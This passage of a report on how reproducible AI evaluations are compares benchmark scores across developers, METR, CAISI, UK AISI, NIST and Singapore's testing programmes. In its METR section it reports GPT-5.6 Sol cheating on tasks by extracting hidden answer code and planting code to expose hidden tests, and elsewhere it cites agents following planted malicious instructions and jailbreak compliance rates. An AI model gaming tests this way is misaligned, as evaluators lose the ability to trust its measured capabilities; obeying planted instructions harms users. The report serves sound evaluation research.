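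News reports often compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and says that TNW had made the same comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of retained reasoning and condensed conversations on Sol. If these features tripled the 7.8 per cent, Sol would have scored about 23 per cent. Astra would still be far ahead, but by less than the news reports suggested.

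Both Astra scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its own developer built for it. A safety tester who wants to know the most Astra can do needs the adapter score, since an attacker could use those features too. ARC Prize now sensibly publishes both scores with labels. The harness code is public, but outside teams cannot rerun the test on the same games because ARC Prize restricts access to them.

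### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures AI agents by their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It gives the model tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β),

where T is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals T, the chance is one half.

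METR (2026) got three very different values of T for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs, because the model often cheated. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | What the rule assumes |
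|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task |
| As success | Over 270 hours | The model could have solved the task honestly |

Long tasks have so much influence because METR's suite contains few of them. If the model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve never falls to 50 per cent within the range of the data, so T depends on extrapolation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

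METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a user who wants the task done properly but may understate what the model can do. Discarding the attempts probably biases the result, because a model may cheat more often on tasks it finds hard. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Even the lowest figure could be too high if METR missed some cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

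Although its own measurement failed, METR concluded that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it relied partly on the developer's data. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR said the review was meant to check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

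### The same coding test at CAISI and at the developers

Gaps between laboratories are harder to explain because several things change at once. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. In each task, the model has to fix a reported problem, and the harness runs tests on the fix. The table compares the scores developers announced when they released four models with the scores CAISI published in December 2025, in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

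| Model | Developer's score (%) | CAISI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 74.9 | 63.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 72.5 | 66.7 | 5.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 71.3 | 56.2 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 66.0 | 54.8 | 11.2 |

CAISI's scores are lower than the developers' for all four models, by enough to change the order: GPT-5 ranks above Opus 4 on the developers' figures but below it on CAISI's. OpenAI left out 23 tasks that did not work on its own computers, but this explains little of the gap in GPT-5's scores, because counting all 23 as failures would still have given it 71.5 per cent.

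In a later report, CAISI (2026) acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and named differences in prompts, agent software and token limits as the likely causes. This is plausible because a developer can tune its agent software to its own model, while CAISI uses the same software for every model. But the published scores don't show how much each difference contributed. To find out, CAISI could run one model with the developer's software and CAISI's token limit, then change the limit.

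### When every laboratory makes the same mistake

Laboratories can also agree closely on a score that is wrong because the benchmark is faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a programmer who solved every task correctly would score about 84 per cent.

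In a May 2026 report, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81 per cent and Opus 4.6 at 79 per cent. Two models this close to the limit may differ in ability by much more than 2 points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original repair could even pass a test that rejects other correct repairs. Because such tests lower scores and prior exposure to the problems raises them, there is no simple way to correct a published score.

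FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose development OpenAI funded, had errors too. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems across the whole set. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Epoch's corrected set, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98 per cent. One problem out of 43 is worth about 2.3 points, so the 0.4-point difference is less than one problem.

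If two laboratories had used the old set to test a model that correctly solved ten problems with wrong answers in the key, both would have marked all ten as failures. They would have reported the same score, 20 points too low, and someone would have had to check the questions to find the mistake.

### British and American tests, 2024 to 2026

Agencies have seldom published separate results for the same closed model. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes reported on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both institutes covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but their topics overlapped more than their tests did.

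In their hacking tests, o1 ranked differently against the comparison models. The American institute, now CAISI, used the 40 public tasks of Cybench. o1 solved 45 per cent of them and the best comparison model 35 per cent. UK AISI used a set that included tasks it had written privately. On the tasks it rated at apprentice level, o1 solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model 46 per cent.

The institutes ran different tests, so their differing results don't show a failure of reproducibility. They are a reason not to treat "hacking ability" as a single quantity that any hacking test will measure. The American lead was also only four tasks out of 40.

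By July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI were reporting a single set of results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from Moonshot AI. On ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

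The agencies also let Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The agencies called the results preliminary and said Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was less certain than those of other models because they had estimated it from ExploitBench alone. They also noted that the network had no active defenders.

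Pooling the work probably saved time, but it meant the two teams' results could not be compared. The agencies did not report separate British and American scores, so their agreement on the conclusions is not evidence that either could have reproduced the other's measurements.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's public model reports deal mainly with Chinese open-weight models and use American ones for comparison. The first, in September 2025, tested three models from DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek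 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The presentation gave readers a reason to be suspicious. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced in the news release that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A government that promotes its own industry had chosen which foreign products to examine and then used the findings to advertise that industry. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a good reason to check whether CAISI publishes results its superiors would not welcome.

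In its December report, CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking 93.1 per cent on one mathematics test and GPT-5 91.8. It also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek report found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less. By May 2026, CAISI had found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its report on GLM-5.2 described that model as potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. The report added that such safeguards matter less when the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around them.

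CAISI's cost comparison counted only the tasks that both models solved, so a model whose failed attempts are expensive looks cheaper than it is. The comparison also used only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because no other met CAISI's conditions on price and performance.

### Eight months or two

The clearest disagreement between a developer and an agency is over DeepSeek V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own data, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In CAISI's evaluation, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old.

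The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to make sure it was running the model correctly. On six public benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming, CAISI's scores for V4 ranged from 5 points below Opus 4.6 to 5 points above it. On the other three tests, which DeepSeek did not report, V4 was well behind:

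| Test | Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46 | 32 | CAISI built the set from a public platform |
| Translating programs (PortBench) | 60 | 44 | CAISI keeps them private |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 63 | 46 | ARC Prize shares them with few others |

One explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4 on public benchmarks or very similar material. Another is that the public tests are too easy to separate the models. Both models score above 90 per cent on the mathematics tests, for example, which leaves little room for a gap. V4 may also be worse at hacking, programming in unfamiliar settings and abstract puzzles. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. DeepSeek's selection would be equally convincing only if it had made a similar commitment.

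To combine the nine tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is rated 1,260 and V4 is rated 800. On a task that V4 solves half the time, the 460-point gap raises the odds from 1:1 to about 14:1, so the method predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time.

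CAISI's single rating gives equal weight to five fields, so the one hacking benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. A rating weighted mostly towards mathematics would show a much smaller lag. CAISI also ran V4 on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the full score of 32 per cent with the same statistical method. Outside teams could check much of the report because V4's weights and most of the benchmarks are public, but they cannot rerun PortBench.

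### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in its hallucination tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as the Claude models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse.

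Rival AI companies know how to test language models and have no reason to flatter each other's products. But Anthropic and OpenAI each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have made both more polite. Each company's tests may also have favoured its own models, because a company that uses a test during development tends to fix the faults the test detects. Anthropic's favourable result for OpenAI's o3 suggests that this advantage was not decisive.

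The two companies used different tests, so they did not measure reproducibility. The exchange was more useful for finding problems that a developer's own tests had missed.

### What NIST asks evaluators to report

Several of these disputes would be easier to settle if evaluators reported more. NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing, known as AI 800-2, is voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through its practices one by one. Evaluators should define their objective, choose benchmarks that fit it, document the test settings, look for faults, analyse uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. CAISI wrote the draft, so it is fair to hold CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 to it:

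| What the draft asks for | What CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|
| Objective and benchmarks | Both, with a commitment to the benchmarks in advance |
| Test settings | Agent software, token budgets and hardware, but not the number of attempts per task |
| Search for faults | A successful check against DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for overall ratings, but not for single benchmarks or the eight-month lag |
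| Data | Benchmark scores, but no results for single tasks and no transcripts |
| Qualified claims | Notes on SWE-bench Verified, ARC-AGI-2 and the estimated hacking score |

The report covers evaluation settings well, but uncertainty and data less well. It omits both uncertainty intervals and transcripts. The missing intervals are the larger failing, because the draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Results for individual tasks would let outsiders recalculate the lag with different weights.

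A companion report deals with the statistics. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains that one score can answer two questions. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly these questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions, the model answers question *j* correctly with probability pⱼ, and the tester asks each question K times. The squared standard errors are then

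- benchmark accuracy: average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (nK);
- generalized accuracy: variance of pⱼ / n + average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (nK).

More attempts at each question shrink only the term containing K. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and V4 scored 90 per cent. If V4 always answers the same 90 per cent correctly and always misses the rest, its benchmark accuracy is known exactly, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of about 2 points and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 86 to 94. Opus 4.6 scored 91 and GPT-5.4 mini 87, so these scores are weak evidence that any of the three is better than the others at graduate-level science. CAISI did not say which kind of accuracy its benchmark scores represent.

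Princeton University researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, usually repeating each task five times, and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly. Two agents can both succeed 70 per cent of the time, but if one always fails the same tasks, a company can avoid giving it those tasks. It can't do that with an agent that fails unpredictably. The researchers are right about agents, given how often those in the institutes' hacking tests solved a task on one attempt and failed it on the next.

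### Which comparisons reach the public

Comparing two evaluators' published scores requires both to have tested the same model on the same benchmark and released the results. This selects for popular public benchmarks, which are also the most likely to be in training data or too easy for the best models.

Developers add to the bias by choosing which scores to publish. If a company runs 20 benchmarks and announces only the 12 on which its model did best, outsiders have no score to check on the other eight. But journalists and researchers are more likely to write about a startling gap than about two scores that match, so the well-known cases probably exaggerate the usual disagreement. Because these biases are in opposite directions, an average of the gaps described here would not be a sound measure of reproducibility.

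Results from secret tests are not published, so outsiders cannot compare CAISI's results for unreleased American models with the developers' own. The published results are therefore most informative about Chinese models that anyone can download, and provide very little information about how often CAISI and an American developer disagree before a release.

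## Pilots and running costs: how far testing can be scaled

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. If it had been funded at that rate since August 2024, when it signed its first agreements with developers, it had about $17.5 million to spend over those 21 months, or at most about $440,000 per evaluation. The real figure is probably much lower, because CAISI also writes guidance and works with other agencies.

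UK AISI says it had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025, about two years after it opened. On roughly $80 million a year, that comes to about $5 million per model. This is twelve times the American figure per evaluation, but the two are not directly comparable, because UK AISI also pays for research grants and for software that other institutes use, and CAISI may count several evaluations of the same model. NIST also gave no breakdown of the 40 evaluations in its announcement, and each could be anything from an afternoon's run of a public benchmark to a month of attempts to break a model's safeguards.

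Shortages of expert staff, secure access to models and data, computing power, or time before a release can limit the number of tests. More money would help CAISI, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to provide it. But the centre has also lost staff and has no permanent director, and even with a generous budget, it would take time to recruit or train people who can judge whether a model's answer about nerve agents is dangerous.

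### How quickly the runs multiply

The network's third joint exercise is a useful example of the work involved. In its cybersecurity strand, Seah and colleagues used 119 hacking tasks and two models, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The number of runs is

runs = tasks × attempts × models × settings,

where a setting is one combination of prompt, temperature, tools and limits. One setting therefore takes 119 × 10 × 2 = 2,380 runs and at most 5.95 billion tokens. Actual use is lower, because many agents finish or give up early.

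| Design | Runs | Most tokens it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, one setting | 2,380 | 6 billion |
| Two models, five settings | 11,900 | 30 billion |
| Ten models, five settings | 59,500 | 149 billion |
| The same, repeated by three institutes | 178,500 | 446 billion |

The institutes limited the number of runs by changing one setting at a time. Suppose a team wants to compare three prompts, four temperatures and two token limits on two models. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 configurations, or 16,660 runs. Testing every combination takes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 configurations, or 57,120 runs. The smaller design cannot detect effects that depend on a combination, such as a prompt that helps only at high temperatures.

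A government can afford the computing at this scale. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the basic test would cost at most about $12,000, and the version with ten models and five settings about $300,000. Some tests cost much more per model. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness cost about $26,100. If each run took half an hour, 100 virtual machines working in parallel would finish the 2,380 runs in about 12 hours.

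Reading the transcripts takes longer, but it is how the institutes found the faults in their virtual machines. Reading half of the 2,380 transcripts at five minutes each would take about 100 hours. With ten models and five settings, it would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Making five attempts per task instead of ten would halve these times, and the institutes saw little benefit from the extra five.

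### Shared test software

Institutes can save a lot of work by sharing software. UK AISI gives away its Inspect software, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation develops a similar package called Moonshot, and other institutes have used CAISI's version of the Cybench hacking tasks. Funders can also encourage sharing. In its call for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving encouraged applicants to build their tests in Inspect.

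Shared software lets teams store questions, give an agent its tools, record its steps and score its answers in the same way. A second team can rerun a test from the same files and compare the logs line by line. But the software does not keep the model version, hosting company, prompt, token limit or judge model the same between runs. The test's author has to specify these, and the second team has to use the same ones.

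Most of the work of making a test also remains. For the leaks and fraud strand of the third exercise, the institutes took tasks from seven public benchmarks, but they had to adapt tasks before loading them into Moonshot. Some tasks came from tests for chatbots, so the institutes changed requests for instructions on how to do something into orders to do it. One benchmark relied on websites, so they redesigned its tasks around software tools. For two others, they wrote simulated tools by hand from the published specifications.

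Some of the original benchmarks used a language model to simulate tool replies. This is flexible, but the same request can produce a different reply each time. The institutes instead wrote tools with fixed replies, so that agents working in different languages would face the same conditions. This work required people who understood the software, the risk and the language, and their time remains the main bottleneck even when the software is shared.

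### NIST's central held-out tests

Another solution is for one organisation to keep the secret questions and run the tests for everyone. NIST launched such a service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) invites some organisations to provide data and others to provide models. One of the first three tests concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. It works as follows:

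1. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. In the early phases, NIST selects datasets by how easy they will be to add and how much impact it expects.
2. NIST publishes a specification. For the quantum dot test, NIST (2026) lists 641 images of electrical measurements. An algorithm estimates the probability that each image shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot, and four experts independently checked the labels.
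3. A model provider accepts the rules and submits a model that works with NIST's interface. NIST tests models in the order in which they arrive, as capacity allows.
4. NIST gives the model one image at a time with a fixed prompt. The model returns three probabilities.
5. NIST scores the answers and estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score on many random resamples of the images.
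6. NIST posts the results for every submitted system and identifies the organisation that submitted it, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

The score is a mean squared error:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (oᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼ)² / 3,

where n is the number of images, oᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to state j on image i, and lᵢⱼ is the label. A perfect score is zero. Suppose an image shows a double dot, so the label is (0, 0, 1), and the model answers (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Its error on that image is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.05. A program that ignored the image and gave each state a probability of one third would have an error of 0.22.

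In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one system, an open model from autumn 2025 that NIST calls Example Model 1. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

| Test | Trials | Score (95% interval) | Score for a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genetic variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.5 |
| Public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | Depends on how the test weights the two kinds of error |

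In the genetics test, the model must judge whether software identified a set of genetic variants correctly. The score averages the rates of the two kinds of error, so a program that always answered "yes" would get 0.5. The example model therefore did worse on two of the three tests than a program that ignored the images. The tests may be too hard for it, or it may have misinterpreted the fixed prompt. The confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of images, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

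AITE reduces two of the problems with separately published scores. Models take the same test in the same way, and developers cannot hide their scores afterwards, whereas developers in Scale AI's planned service could choose whether to share their results. However, a company that expects a bad score can still decline to submit its model to NIST.

Secure access still limits how far testing can be scaled. To test a closed model, NIST has to run a copy on its own computers or send the secret images to the developer. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but unclassified material. A developer might want stronger protection for a model that cost billions of dollars to build.

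The supply of experts also limits growth. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but its road map has four phases without dates, and in the first it will accept only "a very limited number" of new tests and models. If 300 tests each needed four experts to check the labels, as the quantum dot test did, NIST would have to fill 1,200 expert assignments. NIST also warns that a model's performance on the three current tests may not carry over to new data and tasks, so high scores on them would be weak evidence of the model's general reliability.

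### Singapore's market of outside testers

Singapore has tried to increase testing capacity by building a market of private testing firms. In February 2025, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 deployers, organisations that used or sold AI applications, worked with 16 testing firms. Some found their own partners, and the foundation matched others. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore.

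The 17 applications included an airport chatbot, a tool that summarised medical reports and an assistant for detecting money laundering. Twelve were for staff and five for customers or the public. The tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the underlying language model. For instance, a hospital tool with an excellent language model can still fail because it retrieves the wrong document.

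IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. The pilot therefore shows how the firms worked and what obstacles they met, but not whether the applications were safe or the testers' conclusions were right.

The effort was modest. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. Most used a few hundred test cases. At 100 hours each, testing 1,000 applications would occupy about 60 full-time people for a year, which a national industry could manage. Computing costs did not seem significant, though not all participants shared them. The difficulties that participants reported were mostly about data and access:

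| Difficulty | Number of use cases |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| Access to the application's interface, or its speed | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security | 5 |
| Seeing the steps inside the application | 4 |
| Access to subject experts | 4 |
| Repeating a result | 3 |

Test data is scarce partly because experts are scarce. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but people still had to annotate them before a tester could use them for automated scoring. Access also took time, as ten of the testers used their own platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network within a few weeks. At least two deployers gave the tester access to a staging environment, a copy of the system for trials.

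The pilot produced only three reports of trouble with repeatability, but it hardly tested reproducibility. Two testers examined the Changi Airport chatbot, and they did different jobs. PRISM Eval attacked it in six areas of content safety, while Guardrails AI simulated customers to look for false information, toxic content and unnecessary refusals. The participants' wish list in AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* includes standards under which "same system, two testers = same outcome".

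The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes engagements of up to three months that end in a published case study or report. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the programme had tested 30 applications by May 2026. The pilot accounted for 17 of these, so the sandbox had added about 13 in its first ten months. That is slow for a scheme meant to help a market grow, but the sandbox accepts only applications from which its organisers will learn something new, so it does not try to test as many as possible.

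Singapore then began to accredit testing firms. Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证* reported the launch on 14 October 2026. The first five accredited firms, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan, had all taken part in the pilot. Accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of testing. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks a firm's technical skills, finances, track record and capacity, and charges no fee. Its published criteria do not require two firms to test the same system and compare results.

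Accreditation may help deployers avoid weak testers. Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung told The Straits Times that many testers may only run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). Leung has an interest in saying this because his firm sells customised testing, but his warning is plausible, since public prompts are cheap and test data were the most common problem in the pilot.

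Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarks and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make results more reproducible and comparable. A common method would make comparisons easier, but someone would still have to test whether different firms get the same results with it.

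Britain has similar bottlenecks. *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary of government policy by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that testing and audit firms struggle to find qualified people and to get information from the companies they assess. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), runs a scheme for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets, with the testing company Advai as its technical partner (FCA, 2025). The second group has only eight firms. They began testing in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027 (FCA, 2026).

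Singapore's experience may not carry over to frontier models. An airport can let testers examine its chatbot, but a developer may regard an unreleased model as one of its most valuable secrets. Coefficient Giving warns that outside testers' access is already significantly limited and that tighter security will limit it further. Testers also have less time before a release. The two to four weeks that many pairs in the pilot needed would use up much or nearly all of the 30 days allowed under Executive Order 14409, and a serious test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could take longer.

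### Automated grading and test-writing

Since experts are scarce, testers use language models to grade answers and write tests. Models graded answers in 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 use cases, and people reviewed answers in about as many. (The foundation's text and table swap the two figures.) Some testers also used simpler methods, such as ordinary scripts. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve used them to compare the facts in a summary with the correct ones and to check whether the recommendation followed the medical guidelines. Such scripts give the same result every time, but they only work where the right answer is definite.

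Automation is necessary for finding rare failures. If a system fails on a fraction p of prompts, the number of independent prompts a tester needs for a probability c of seeing at least one failure is

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, wrote in the pilot's report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99 per cent confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time. The formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 prompts. With 300 cases, a typical size in the pilot, a tester can be 95 per cent confident of seeing a failure only if it occurs at least 1 per cent of the time.

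Language models can write that many prompts, but people still have to check the judge model's grades. Suppose a tester runs 30,000 prompts and three cause real failures. If the judge model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless replies, it will produce about 300 false alarms, and someone will have to read them to find the three failures. One per cent would be very low compared with the third joint exercise, in which judge models disagreed with people on 23 to 28 per cent of transcripts.

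People do not have to check more grades as the number of runs grows, which is the best argument for automated grading. If they check a random sample of 100 grades and disagree with 10, the standard error of the estimated disagreement rate is 3 percentage points, whether the automated judge graded 1,000 replies or a million. But the judge may be less accurate in another language or on another risk, so each combination needs its own sample. At 100 checks per combination, nine languages and two risks would take 1,800 checks.

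Checking agents takes longer than checking chatbots, because an agent can reach the right result in a harmful way. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that IMDA published a starter kit for testing agents in October 2026, which recommends examining an agent's whole sequence of reasoning and actions. IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. These companies know a lot about agents, but they also have an interest in how hard the recommended tests are.

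Tests written by models can miss problems too. In the pilot, the tester Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. This quickly checks whether the chatbot reports the document correctly, but it will not reveal that the document fails to cover something drivers often ask. Guardrails AI reduced this problem at Changi Airport by asking staff to help invent typical customers before a model wrote prompts for those customers. Expert time remains the bottleneck, though automation lets testers use it on samples and unusual cases instead of on every reply.

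### ARIA and tests with human participants

Evaluators need human participants to answer some questions, because people use AI systems in ways that test-writers do not expect. NIST designed its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme partly to answer such questions. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators check how an application responds to prepared prompts. In red teaming, people try to cause harmful outcomes and get past the safeguards. In field testing, people use the application much as ordinary customers would.

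Each test takes place in a scenario, such as one in which an application has to discuss television series without giving away the plot. This is a harmless stand-in for keeping protected information secret, so participants do not need a security clearance. NIST supplies "test packets" that describe what counts as unsafe behaviour in each scenario. Evaluators can then compare results across the levels of testing. For example, an application might pass every prepared prompt but give away an ending after ten minutes of friendly conversation.

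NIST wrote the plan before the pilot took place, so it describes the pilot's design but gives no evidence of how well the method works or what it costs. The main expense is likely to be people's time. If 100 participants each spent an hour with each application, testing 17 applications, as many as in Singapore's pilot, would take 1,700 hours, plus the time needed to annotate the conversations. The annotation toolkit that the NIST AI Consortium is helping to build could reduce the annotation time but not the participants' hours.

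NIST is also trying to get more organisations to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported that in August 2026 NIST released a draft guide, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which sets out a four-stage method for building customised evaluations. This would reduce the work for central agencies and could produce tests that fit each use better. But if two hospitals each built their own tests, they could not easily compare their scores.

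### More tests with the same mistakes

Each of these methods can produce more results, but more results are not necessarily more reliable. Suppose several teams test a model and average their scores. Part of the error in each score is common to all the teams, for instance because they use the same harness, and the rest varies independently between teams. If these parts have standard deviations s and e, the average of k teams has a standard error of

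√(s² + e²/k).

If the error from a shared harness (s) is 4 percentage points and each team's own error (e) is 3, one team's result has a standard error of 5 points. Averaging the results of ten teams that use the same harness reduces it only to 4.1, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 4. If each team built its own harness, so that all the errors were independent, averaging ten teams' results would reduce it to 1.6.

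Shared questions have the same effect, as with the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. Accredited testers could also share a weakness if they all relied on the same public jailbreak prompts. An application might resist those prompts in five separate tests and still fail against a new one.

A fault in shared tools matters less for ranking models if it lowers every score by about the same amount. But it could still lead a regulator to make the wrong decision about a model whose score is near a safety threshold.

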